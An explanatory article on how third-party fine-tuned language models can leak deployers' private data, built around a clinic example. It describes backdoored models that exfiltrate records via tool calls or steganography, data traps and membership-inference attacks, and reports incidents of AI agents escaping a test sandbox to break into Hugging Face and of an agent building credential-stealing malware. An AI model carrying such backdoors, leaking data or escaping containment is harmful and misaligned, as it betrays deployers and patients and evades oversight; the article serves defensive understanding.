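# Privacy risks of running third-party fine-tuned models on private data

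## How private data reaches a model that someone else trained

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most organisations start from an existing one. Often somebody else has already fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further on a smaller dataset to change its skills or behaviour.

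A supplier fine-tunes a model and publishes, sells or hosts it. The deployer, the organisation that runs the model on private data, then gives it documents, customer records and sometimes passwords, because the model cannot do the work without them. This creates a privacy risk because the supplier has already shaped the model's behaviour before the deployer makes its first request. If the fine-tuning was careless or malicious, private data can leak through the model even if it otherwise works well.

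A small clinic serves as a running example. Its doctors write many letters to patients and hospitals. The clinic downloads a model from a public website that was already fine-tuned for medical correspondence, and fine-tunes it again on a few thousand of its past patient letters so that the drafts match the clinic's style. It then connects the model to the patient records, to a memory store that keeps notes between sessions, and to web search for looking up drug guidance and the addresses of other practices. The supplier is whoever did the medical fine-tuning, which may be a company or one person known by a username.

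### From base model to deployer

The chain begins with the developer of the base model, who chooses the original training data and does the large-scale training. Everyone further along the chain inherits the results of that work. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), only a few organisations train base models, because doing so takes more resources than any other way of producing a model.

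Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning datasets usually contain a few hundred to several thousand examples, according to *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and they often come from specialised fields such as medicine and law. A supplier can update every weight in the model (full fine-tuning) or leave the base model alone and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the base model's behaviour. The best-known kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose one of the model's weight tables, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and trains two smaller tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

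An adapter is therefore a small file that people can share separately from the base model. Despite its size, it can have a large effect on the model's behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used LoRA adapters to train a backdoor into a model, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. Adapters also depend on the exact version of the base model. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, loading one onto a different version gives undefined behaviour, and no standard software checks for the mismatch.

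A re-packager often sits between the supplier and the deployer. Many re-packagers quantise models, which means storing each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Others merge several models by averaging their weights without further training, and the merged model inherits from all of its sources. If the clinic's model were a merge of a medical model and a general chat model, it could carry over behaviours from both suppliers, including one whose name the clinic never saw. A re-packager also has the full weights and could retrain the model before passing it on. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that re-packagers such as lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community accounted for over 22% of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models, though that count includes image models as well as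 language models.

Hugging Face is a model hub that hosts more than two million models. It stores their files and controls what visitors see beside them, such as download counts, documentation and security warnings. Uploaders supply much of the information it displays about how a model was derived from others. A tag on a model's page identifies its parent, and *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, relies on that tag to count derivatives. If an uploader omits the tag, the model is not linked to its parent.

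A fine-tuned model can be several generations removed from its base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on the hub. One IBM base model had 146 derivatives over five generations. Of its eighteen direct descendants, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantised copies, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. Most of the derivatives therefore descended from two models that IBM may not have made. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,859 applications and found that 42.8% of the models depended on other models.

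In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build software on Hugging Face models and found that fewer than a third (31.4%) traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Only 95 of the more than 1,800 people invited responded, so the figure is rough. Even deployers who look further may find no documentation. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card, the page on which a supplier describes what a model is for and how it was made. Longpre and colleagues also report that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

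Public warnings do not reliably stop people from using a model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models that a security scanner had publicly flagged, and found 3,757 of them in use in open-source code and 419 fine-tuned derivatives on the hub. None of the recurring patterns it identified in the code that loads these models included a check of where the model came from. The flags cover dangers such as files that run hostile code on loading and tampering with a model's architecture, so a model that has learned to leak private data can still pass the scan.

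The last party to change the model is the deployer. The clinic adds its own fine-tuning, writes the standing instructions and decides which tools to connect. This can alter its legal position as well as the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, which can include fine-tuning it, takes on the duties of a provider, as the EDPB Support Pool of Experts' *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) explains. (Outside contractors wrote that report for the European Data Protection Board, and it is not the Board's official position.)

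### Why nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights

The clinic's model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "open source" for fuller releases, though people often use it for open-weight models too. Meta's Llama models, for example, are open-weight but come with restrictive licences and without the training code. A deployer who downloads an open-weight model may know very little about how the supplier made it.

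Having the weights is also much less useful than having a program's source code. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained ones. If a script copies patient records to an outside server, a competent reader can find the instruction that does it. Fine-tuning that produces the same behaviour leaves only small changes across a great many numbers, none of which represents "send" or "patient". Researchers have built statistical tests that look for traces of tampering in weights, but these tests make errors, and running one is very different from reading a program.

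The usual checks on downloaded software cannot show how a model was trained. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that the clinic's copy is identical to the supplier's, but not what went into the training. Ordinary software allows a stronger check, in which an outsider rebuilds the program from its source code and compares the result bit for bit. Training does not repeat exactly enough for that. Small differences from rounding and from the order in which graphics processors schedule their work compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same training procedure give different weights. Even if the supplier published its medical dataset and its full training procedure, the clinic could not confirm by rerunning the training that they produced the published model. A signed statement from the supplier still requires the clinic to trust the signer, since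 whoever controls the training machines can produce a valid signature for a tampered model.

So deployers judge models by their behavior. Pallakonda and colleagues describe the typical customer as one who picks a model on its benchmark scores and then treats it as a black box. Benchmark scores are a reasonable way to find out whether a model writes good letters, but they are weak evidence about behavior that the benchmark doesn't trigger.

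### Where the private data sits

Private data reaches the model through the deployer's fine-tuning set, the context and the runtime environment, and each route exposes it differently.

The fine-tuning set is the clinic's collection of past letters. Training adjusts the weights to make text like those letters more likely, and the model may memorise particular passages, such as a name next to a diagnosis. Anything it memorises stays in the weights after the clinic deletes the letters, and is present in every copy of the model. Du and colleagues note that fine-tuning typically involves more sensitive data than the original training, because it uses real examples to teach the model a specialised job. They also describe attacks in which the supplier prepares the model to memorise more of the data the customer later fine-tunes it on.

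The context is everything the model can read while answering: instructions, documents, memory and tool results. When a doctor asks for a referral letter, the clinic's software fetches the relevant records and adds them to the context with the request. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. It does not change the model's weights, but in practice copies of the data remain elsewhere after the letter is finished. The EDPB Support Pool of Experts warns of insecure logs and caches that hold queries and retrieved documents, and of outside search services that receive the queries. A note saved in the memory store during one patient's session may also appear in the context for another's.

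The runtime environment is the computer system around the model, including the passwords and keys that its tools use. A language model cannot open a database by itself. It writes a tool call, which asks the surrounding software to run a search, a command or another action, and the software does so with its own credentials. The password to the records system therefore need not appear in the model's context, but whether the model can reach it depends on the tools. The clinic's model cannot reach the password if it can only look up one patient at a time and search the web, but if the IT department lets it run commands on the server, one command can open the configuration file where the password is stored.

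Broad access of this kind is common in agents, which are systems that let a model carry out a task through many tool calls in a row. Frameworks such as OpenClaw run a downloaded model on the user's own machine with access to files and the command line. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users check each tool call at first, switch to automatic approval after a run of good results, and end up reading only the agent's own summary of what it did.

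### Hosted and self-hosted use

Who can see the data also depends on whose computers run the model. With a hosted model, the deployer sends each prompt over the internet to the supplier or one of its partners. The supplier receives the private data as a normal part of the service, so it does not need hidden behaviour in the model to obtain it. The deployer relies mostly on contracts, retention settings and the law for protection.

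Terms for data use and retention vary. According to *Your data*, OpenAI's documentation for developers, the company does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. By default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses, though customers can apply for an exemption. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and data associated with fine-tuning jobs until somebody deletes them. A deployer that buys an application built on such a service may not control these settings. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, points out that in this case the application's provider, not the lawyer, chooses the retention period.

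Data can also travel further than the customer expects, even when the model does nothing unusual. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had sent users' chatbot prompts to Volcano, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports the regulator's estimate that information from around 1.5 million users may have gone abroad improperly. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The regulator considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek blocked it.

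With a self-hosted model, the supplier receives no data by default. The clinic runs the weights on its own server, and the weights themselves cannot open a network connection. Some older file formats can run code when loaded, but this is an ordinary malware risk that hub scanners check for, and safer formats exist. A deployer can also run open weights on rented cloud machines, in which case the cloud company holds the data and the supplier still sees none of it.

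A self-hosted model can leak data only through an exfiltration channel, a route from the deployer's system to an attacker. The clinic has several possible channels. Patients and other hospitals read its letters. If it shares its fine-tuned model with a partner clinic or uploads it to the hub, the recipients also get whatever the model memorised. Every web search sends text to another company's servers, so a query that combines a patient's name with a rare diagnosis discloses both to that company, even if nobody intended harm. OpenAI's agreement for handling American health data in its own hosted service does not cover web search with live internet access. Running the model in-house removes the supplier's automatic view of the prompts, so a supplier who wants the clinic's records must arrange to receive them through one of these routes.

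## What an attacker who supplies the model needs

Once the clinic has downloaded its model, the supplier can no longer change it. The model runs on the clinic's server under the clinic's instructions, and the supplier does not know what the doctors will ask it to write. A supplier who wants the patient records therefore has to train the model in advance to leak them, then wait for data to arrive from a system the supplier does not control. The attack depends on several conditions, and a defender can interfere with most of them.

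### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In this one, the attack comes through a component that the deployer trusts. The clinic deliberately gives the model access to patient records, so the records system answers the model's requests because they come from an authorised account. An outside hacker would first have to get past the password, but a model with hidden behaviour already has whatever permissions the clinic has granted it.

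The attacker wants private data, but also needs the model to stay in use. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) expresses these aims as two conditions on a backdoored model f. For an ordinary input x, the output should be close to the correct one, f(x) ≈ y. For T(x), the same input with the trigger added, the output should be the one the attacker chose, f(T(x)) = y_target. If the model fails the first condition, it writes poor letters and the clinic stops using it, perhaps before it has leaked anything. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model should run on standard software without unusual code, and that the hidden behaviour should survive further fine-tuning. The clinic's model would have to meet that last requirement straight away, because the clinic retrains it on its own letters.

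A malicious supplier chooses the model's training data and training method and writes its public description. The description helps the attacker pick victims. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), the attacker advertises the model as a specialist for one profession, so that the people who download it are likely to hold the data the attacker wants. For example, a model for medical correspondence would mostly attract people with medical records.

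The attacker also knows a good deal about a typical deployment, since many deployers use the same public software to connect models to tools. Learning who has downloaded the model is harder but possible. Hugging Face lets uploaders require visitors to request access to a model, and Meier and colleagues point out that those requests can reveal potential victims to an attacker. Deployers who publish their own fine-tuned version also often name the model they started from.

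Pallakonda and colleagues assume that the attacker who publishes the model does not control the environment in which it runs, the user's prompts, or the victim's monitoring. The supplier of the clinic's model cannot type the trigger into a doctor's request, does not know which web addresses the clinic's network blocks, and cannot tell whether anyone reads the logs.

### Four conditions for a leak

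Private data gets from the deployer to the attacker only if all of the following hold:

1. The model can reach the data, in its context, through a tool, or in its own weights after fine-tuning.
2. Its training makes it act, meaning that it passes the data on, either all the time or when a trigger appears.
3. A channel carries the data out of the deployer's system.
4. The attacker can receive what comes out and make sense of it.

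Suppose the supplier trained the clinic's model so that, whenever a letter mentions a certain drug, the model opens a web page at the supplier's address and includes the patient's name and diagnosis in the request. The model can include these details because the clinic's software has put the patient's record into the context. If the clinic's web tool opens any address the model outputs, the request reaches the supplier's server, and the supplier can read the data in the server's log.

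If the clinic strips names and diagnoses from the text before the model reads it, the request still goes out but contains nothing worth stealing. Names are easier to remove than diagnoses, because software can put a name back afterwards, while the diagnosis is often what the letter is about. If the clinic starts from an honestly trained model, no such request occurs, though the clinic has no sure way to confirm that it has one. If the web tool can open only a short list of drug-guidance sites, the model has no channel for sending data to the supplier. If the tool can only send queries to an ordinary search engine, the patient's name still reaches the search company, but the supplier receives nothing.

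The four conditions have to hold for the same route, so closing one route leaves the others open. If the clinic disconnected the web tool, its letters could still carry data out. In the TrojanStego attack, the model hides data in the wording of normal-looking text, and the attacker only has to read that text. Meier and colleagues suggest that an attacker could obtain it by sending the victim an innocent-looking email and waiting for the reply. The clinic's letter to a new patient could serve the same purpose.

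The conditions also help with reading the success rates that researchers publish. The chance of a leak on a single attempt is a product:

P(leak) = P(reach) × P(act) × P(channel) × P(receive)

Each factor is the chance that its condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. If any factor is zero, the leak cannot happen. The attack success rates for tool-call attacks cover only part of this product. Pallakonda and colleagues count a success when the triggered model writes the malicious tool call, which their models did at least 99.6% of the time. Zhang and Pei also judge activation from the tool calls the model writes. Both experiments give the model access to the data and measure whether it acts, not whether a real deployer's network would let the data out.

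Reducing one of the factors helps much less than removing it, because a model in daily use makes many attempts. Suppose the clinic installs a filter that misses one malicious request in a hundred. If the model shows the behaviour 99.6% of the time when triggered, the attack has about a 1% chance of succeeding each time the trigger appears. If the trigger appears 300 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the filter would almost certainly catch one of the first few attempts, so a clinic that reads its alerts would have time to shut the model down.

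### Who the attacker might be

A malicious supplier is in the strongest position to plant a leak, because it can test the finished model and retrain it if the leak is unreliable. Other people can also plant leaks, and different checks work against them.

An honest supplier can publish a leaking model without knowing it. Suppliers often use training examples that other people wrote or collected, and one of those people may be the attacker. Wen and colleagues studied this case, with an attacker who slips a small number of examples into the supplier's fine-tuning data but has no say in how the training runs and cannot change the weights afterwards.

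The trigger is the length of the input. The poisoned examples are hard to spot because they contain no odd words or invisible characters, only texts of a certain length with the wrong answers. Current language models process the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) in parallel, so developers give them the position of every token. Without the positions, a model could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". As a side effect, the model's internal calculations also reflect the length of the text, and training can tie a behaviour to that length. A long conversation can then set off the behaviour without anyone typing a trigger phrase.

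In the simplest version of the experiment, where the backdoor only made the model misclassify texts, as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough. More complicated behaviour may need more. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a model to make an extra tool call, and the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750. Because fine-tuning datasets are small, a contributor could slip in 90 much more easily than 750. In either case, questioning the supplier would not help the clinic, because the supplier would truthfully say that it had done nothing wrong.

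Comparing hashes with the supplier's files does not reveal whether a re-packager has retrained the model, because quantising changes the files even when the re-packager is honest. The clinic would have to repeat the quantisation itself from the supplier's files, or trust the re-packager as much as it trusts the supplier.

An attacker who breaks into a model hub or steals a supplier's password could replace the supplier's files with altered ones under a name that people already trust. In this case a hash helps, because the replacement's hash will not match the one the clinic recorded for the version it tested. A clinic that keeps using its own stored copy never downloads the replacement. The risk is greater for deployers whose software fetches the latest version automatically.

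### What the published attacks assume

The attacker does not write the deployer's prompts, so the trigger for the leak has to reach the model some other way. Wen and colleagues distinguish two situations. In one, the attacker or an accomplice is also a user of the deployed model and can enter the trigger directly, which could happen if the clinic put its model behind a chat window on its website. In the other, the users are victims as well and the trigger has to come up in their normal work, so researchers have built triggers out of dates, topics and text length.

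The attacks also differ in how the attacker gets the data back. The data trap of Feng and Tramèr (2024), in which a model's weights store individual examples while the deployer fine-tunes it, requires the most access. According to Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, the attacker must feed arbitrary values into the model's first layer and observe the raw output, which in practice means having the weights. Their extraction backdoor requires only the deployed model's ordinary answers. The attacker sends the model a secret instruction, and it repeats requests from the deployer's fine-tuning data.

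| Study | What the attacker contributes | What the attacker must see afterwards | What triggers the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr, as Zhang and colleagues describe it | The model that the deployer fine-tunes | Weights, or similar access to the model's internals | Nothing further; the model stores the data during fine-tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model that the deployer fine-tunes | Answers to the attacker's own queries | A secret instruction |
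| Wen and colleagues | A few training examples | Answers to queries, or data sent by a tool call | The length of the input |
| Meier and colleagues | The fine-tuned model | Published text or replies | Nothing; the model hides data during normal writing |
| Zhang and Pei | The fine-tuned model and a web server | Incoming web requests | Words from an ordinary topic |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | The fine-tuned model and online storage | Uploaded files | The system date |

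The attacks that recover fine-tuning data work only if the clinic shares its model or lets outsiders query it, so the supplier can't use them to collect the old letters if the clinic keeps the model in its own offices. The two attacks at the bottom of the table target live data and require an agent that can reach the internet. Zhang and Pei assume an agent that can read a store of personal information and freely contact outside addresses. They say this combination is common in self-hosted systems, but concede that hosted services with a strict list of permitted connections are less exposed. Hiding messages in text requires the least from the deployer's system, because most organisations already send text to outsiders.

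Wen and colleagues call their version in which nobody enters the trigger on purpose a proof of concept, not a fully reliable way to extract data. They say the attack becomes less direct if a person has to confirm each tool call.

### How this differs from prompt injection, malicious tools and malware

In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and a model that was not maliciously trained follows them. The attacker has to get that text to each victim's model, and a filter or a person could find it. Behaviour trained into the weights comes with every copy of the model and can start without any suspicious text. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that cleaning the input cannot stop this behaviour unless the defender knows the trigger. In their experiment the trigger was the year in the system date, which a deployer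 has no reason to filter out.

The two attacks differ mainly in how they make the model act. Both require a model that can reach the data, a channel that can carry it and an attacker who can receive it. The clinic can protect itself against both by limiting what its model can read and which addresses its tools can contact. Replacing the model with one from a more trustworthy supplier deals only with the trained-in leak, because the new model may still follow instructions it finds on a web page. An attacker can also combine the methods. In Zhang and Pei's attack, the server that receives the stolen data sends back text that steers the conversation towards details it has not yet received.

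The model is also benign when the attacker publishes a malicious tool for agents to call. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this kind of leak: the agent selects the tool, the agent passes its context to the tool as input, and the tool's code sends that input to the attacker. The paper concentrates on the second condition, which earlier work had largely neglected. A tool usually has no access to the conversation. A malicious address-lookup tool installed by the clinic would normally receive a practice's name and nothing about the patient.

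Jia and colleagues got around this by training a separate language model to write names and descriptions for the tool. The descriptions present extra information as necessary for the tool to work, so agents include their context in the request. The attacker does not need to know which model the victim's agent uses. Encrypting stored files does not prevent the leak, because the agent itself sends the information. A malicious model supplier, unlike the tool's publisher, can train the model to choose a tool and fill in its input. But the supplier has no code of its own running in the deployer's system, so it can use only the tools that the deployer has connected.

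Putting malware in a model's files is simpler than any of these attacks. Code that runs when the files are loaded can search for passwords and send them to the attacker before the model produces any output, so the files don't need to contain a working model, or any model at all. Defenders are better equipped to stop this attack because they can read the code.

### What has happened outside laboratories

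Attackers have repeatedly put malicious files on model hubs. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported a malicious imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. According to infosecge, a security blog, the imitation copied the original's model card almost word for word and gained significant downloads for about two days before HiddenLayer reported it. The attacker did not need to tamper with the real model, because users downloaded the imitation by mistake.

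On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a fake version of a small Llama model that contained code for stealing credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the software company JFrog, which concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malware. The agent first tested it on its own machine, and the test published the agent's own access key and database password. Hours later the account uploaded a second fake model, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face's site showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

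The malware sent what it stole to a repository on Hugging Face. A server that downloads models from Hugging Face must connect to it, so a rule that permits all traffic to that site would also have let the stolen passwords out.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far more serious. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI says its models escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems as a by-product of trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents entered through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run code, then collected credentials and moved through the company's internal systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the activity lasted from 9 to 13 July and that the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for about two and a half days of it.

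For people who download models, the main concern was whether the agents had altered any. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications hosted on the site. The agents gained permission to change some of the company's source code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later technical report, the review found no unauthorised changes to the code, and the published software packages matched their expected fingerprints.

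These findings are reassuring, but they come from the affected company, and noze notes that the technical report is not an outside forensic analysis. The incident also showed that an intruder can break into a hub and gain write access to code. An obvious use of such access would be to replace a popular model's files, though these agents were looking for answers to a test.

Neither these incidents nor the studies in the table include a confirmed real-world case of a supplier's fine-tuning stealing a deployer's data. None of the incidents involved a leak trained into a model's weights, and the researchers in the studies built the compromised models themselves. One possible reason is that attackers have had little need for such leaks, since a fake model containing malware is easier to make and can steal passwords within seconds. Such a leak may also have happened without anyone noticing. JFrog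 could read the malicious code and see where it sent the stolen data, but investigators who suspected a trained-in leak would have to find the trigger first or catch the data as it left.

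## Recovering the data a customer uses for fine-tuning

A model that the clinic fine-tunes on its old letters can memorise parts of them. A malicious supplier can prepare the model to memorise more, or to make the memorised text easier to extract. The supplier can extract that text only once the clinic shares the model or lets outsiders query it.

### The data trap

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) introduced the data trap, a small part of the network that copies one training example into its own weights.

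The attacker makes the trap out of ordinary units, the simple calculations that a neural network consists of. A unit takes a list of numbers x, which represents the input, multiplies each number by a weight, adds a bias b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

h = ReLU(w·x + b)

For each training example, the training software measures how wrong the model's output was (the loss) and calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient). Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output h. If the output is above zero, the gradient for the weights w is g·x, where x is the private input, and the gradient for the bias b is g. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x.

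Suppose the input is x = (0.2, 0.7) and g = 5. The weight gradient is then (1.0, 3.5) and the bias gradient is 5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.2, 0.7), which is exactly x. The attacker does not need to know g beforehand, because the bias gradient equals g.

Researchers had already used this division to attack federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together by sending gradients to a central server. Feng and Tramèr's attacker sees only the finished model, not the gradients. But each training step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate, from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the example above lowers w by (0.1, 0.35) and b by 0.5. The attacker chose the starting weights, so they can compare them with the final weights to find these changes, then divide as before.

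This works only if no other record changes the same unit. If a second record, (0.9, 0.1), later activates the unit with a gradient of 3, the total change is (0.37, 0.38) in w and 0.8 in b. The division then gives about (0.46, 0.48), which matches neither record. Fine-tuning can take thousands of steps, so a trap that kept updating would end up with a useless mixture of records.

The trap therefore has to shut after one use. When it stores a record x̂, the same update lowers the unit's response to any later input x by

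η · g · (x̂·x + 1)

where η is the learning rate. If the inputs contain no negative numbers, the bracket is always at least 1. A large positive g then pushes the response below zero for every later input. A unit in that state outputs zero and receives no gradient, so its weights keep the stored record until training ends.

Whether g is positive depends partly on luck. Feng and Tramèr studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. When the trap opens, its strong signal pushes the classifier towards an arbitrary category. If that category is wrong, g is positive and the trap shuts, but if it is right, g is negative, so the trap opens wider and keeps firing. With C categories, the chance that it shuts is about 1 − 1/C. About one trap in 50 would fail in a model that sorts letters into 50 departments, and about half would fail in a model that sorts them into urgent and routine. A trap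 also fails if two records activate it in the same training step, which blends them, or if no record activates it.

Text adds another difficulty because a language model represents each token separately, so simple traps would catch single words from unrelated sentences. Feng and Tramèr got around this by grouping traps so that each trap in a group responds to one position in the same sentence. They reconstructed dozens of fine-tuning examples in all, including several questions recovered almost perfectly from BERT, an older language model, and recognisable pictures from an image model.

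The attack works only on classifiers, and only if the customer updates all the model's weights. For the strongest version, the attacker also needs the final weights. An attacker who could only query the model recovered whole inputs from simple networks, but not from BERT. The traps also made the models less accurate, and the published results come from training runs in which the model stayed useful. The clinic's model writes letters rather than classifying inputs, so the attack as it stands would not work on it.

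### Traps in adapters

Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to later researchers. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) explain in *MineGrad* why the trap does not work directly on LoRA. The trap relies on the ReLU function to keep a unit's output at zero for every input except one. LoRA's two small tables usually have no such function after them, so every word in the training text contributes to their gradients.

Sami and colleagues solved this by tampering with the base model as well as the adapter. In their design, one word dominates the gradient for each column of table B, so the attacker can recover that word from it. An adapter with eight columns reveals at most eight words per layer, so the attack uses several layers.

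Their attacker runs the central server in federated learning and can change the adapter between rounds and read the gradients each participant sends back. The clinic would be exposed to this attack if it joined a training project run by the supplier. Sami and colleagues acknowledge that the tampered model may train badly, but they assume participants do not watch the training closely enough to notice.

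*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that generate text. It also addressed the fact that the simple division doesn't work with Adam, the method most people use to fine-tune language models. Each Adam update depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one, so the change in a weight no longer reveals a single gradient. Shi and colleagues kept the training examples from mixing by giving each one its own unit, which responds to no other example.

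In tests on four models, including Llama 3.2-3B, the attack rebuilt between 59% and 79% of the fine-tuning samples. The rebuilt texts were close in meaning to the originals, though not always identical. The attack did not reduce the models' performance. However, the attacker needs public data that resembles the victim's, and this attack also takes place in federated learning.

A clinic that trains alone sends no updates to a server, so neither attack applies to it directly. Publishing the finished adapter could expose similar information, because an attacker who supplied the starting adapter could compare the two. Shi and colleagues did not test that case, and their method might not work after a long training run. Still, the results suggest that an adapter's small size does not make it safe to share.

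### Telling whether a record was used in training

An attacker who already has a record may only want to know whether the customer trained on it, which is called membership inference. If the clinic treated only one disease, finding that a person's letter was in the fine-tuning set would reveal that person's diagnosis.

A model usually predicts text it has trained on better than similar text it has not seen, so the attack treats an unusually low loss on a record as evidence that the record was in the training set. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, so *LoRA-Leak* (2025) also uses the public base model for comparison. If a letter is easy for the fine-tuned model to predict but hard for the base model, the fine-tuning data probably included it. Earlier studies had suggested that LoRA protects against membership inference because it trains so few weights, but *LoRA-Leak* argues that they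 overlooked this comparison. The attack can work even if the supplier is not malicious.

A malicious supplier can make the difference much larger. In another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) trained language models to memorise target records before release. Fine-tuning reinforces the model's memory of any target records in the customer's data, while its memory of the others fades. The attacker later checks which records the model still predicts well.

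The main experiment used a small model with 125 million parameters and planted records containing personal details. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of records outside the training set, the attack found 4.9% of the target records in the training set with an untampered model and 87.4% with a tampered one. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 records, 100 of which the clinic used for training. They would wrongly flag 9 records with either model, but would correctly flag about 5 with the untampered model and about 87 with the tampered one, so most of the records flagged using the tampered model would be ones the clinic trained on.

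These figures probably overstate the risk for ordinary records, because each planted record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. The detection rate for the tampered model also depended on the fine-tuning method, falling to 32.6% with LoRA and to 4.9% with a version of LoRA that stores the base model at 4-bit precision. But the tampering also exposed records that the attacker had not targeted. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues detected about 66% of other records of the same kind.

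### Making a model memorise more

To prepare a model for particular records, an attacker must know them in advance. The attack in *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) does not require this. The attacker has only text of the same kind as the customer's, such as other people's medical letters, and uses it to change how much the model memorises when the customer fine-tunes it.

How the supplier does this depends on when the customer stops training. If the clinic always goes through its letters five times, a model that has already learned how medical letters work starts memorising the details of individual letters sooner, because it has little general knowledge left to gain from them. If the clinic instead trains until the drafts are good enough, a slightly worse starting model leaks more, because the clinic has to go through the letters more times to reach the same quality. The supplier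 can also recommend training settings in the model's documentation, and many customers will follow them.

LoRA did not prevent the effect. Liu and colleagues compared an unaltered version of GPT-2, an older language model, with their prepared version, again using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside records. Detection of fine-tuning records rose from 3.1% to 17.4% for a set of company emails and from 26.6% to 52.7% for medical abstracts. Detection was already high for the medical text with the unaltered model, so a clinic's records can be identified as fine-tuning data even if its supplier is honest.

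Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can get the deployed model's loss on any text they choose. The attack by Wen, Marchyok and colleagues also relies on the model's probabilities, though showing only the five most likely tokens at each step did not stop it. A chat service that returns only finished answers would block both attacks as tested.

### A model that repeats its customer's queries

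The extraction backdoor of Zhang and colleagues needs only the model's finished answers to recover the queries in the fine-tuning data. For a chat model, this data usually consists of queries paired with the responses the model should give. In the clinic's case, a query might contain a doctor's notes about a patient, and the response would be the finished letter.

Before releasing the model, the supplier trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data. The instruction specifies an opening word, and the model must output a training query that starts with that word or respond that there is none. The supplier has only its own queries to use for this training. After the customer fine-tunes the model on different queries, the same instruction starts to make it repeat the customer's queries instead.

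This carry-over is surprising. It happens because the model learns a general link between the instruction and whatever it has learned so far about users' queries, rather than just memorising the supplier's queries as the right answers. Fine-tuning changes what the model has learned about queries but leaves the link in place. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's probabilities for the words after "Please" when it followed the instruction with its probabilities for those words in a real user's query. The KL divergence between them, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

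The experiments used the open-weight models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B. The supplier's training set and the two main customer sets each had 5,000 samples. One customer set contained general requests, and the other included questions about finance. Almost none of the customer's queries appeared in the supplier's data. In practical settings, where the attacker had to guess the opening words, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the customer's queries word for word. In ideal settings, where the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, the figure reached 94.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger models leaked more than the smaller ones.

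The opening words are fairly easy to guess because people start their requests in similar ways. The 50 most common opening words in public datasets covered 88.5% of the general requests and 96.4% of the finance requests. The tampered models did as well as untampered ones on standard benchmarks.

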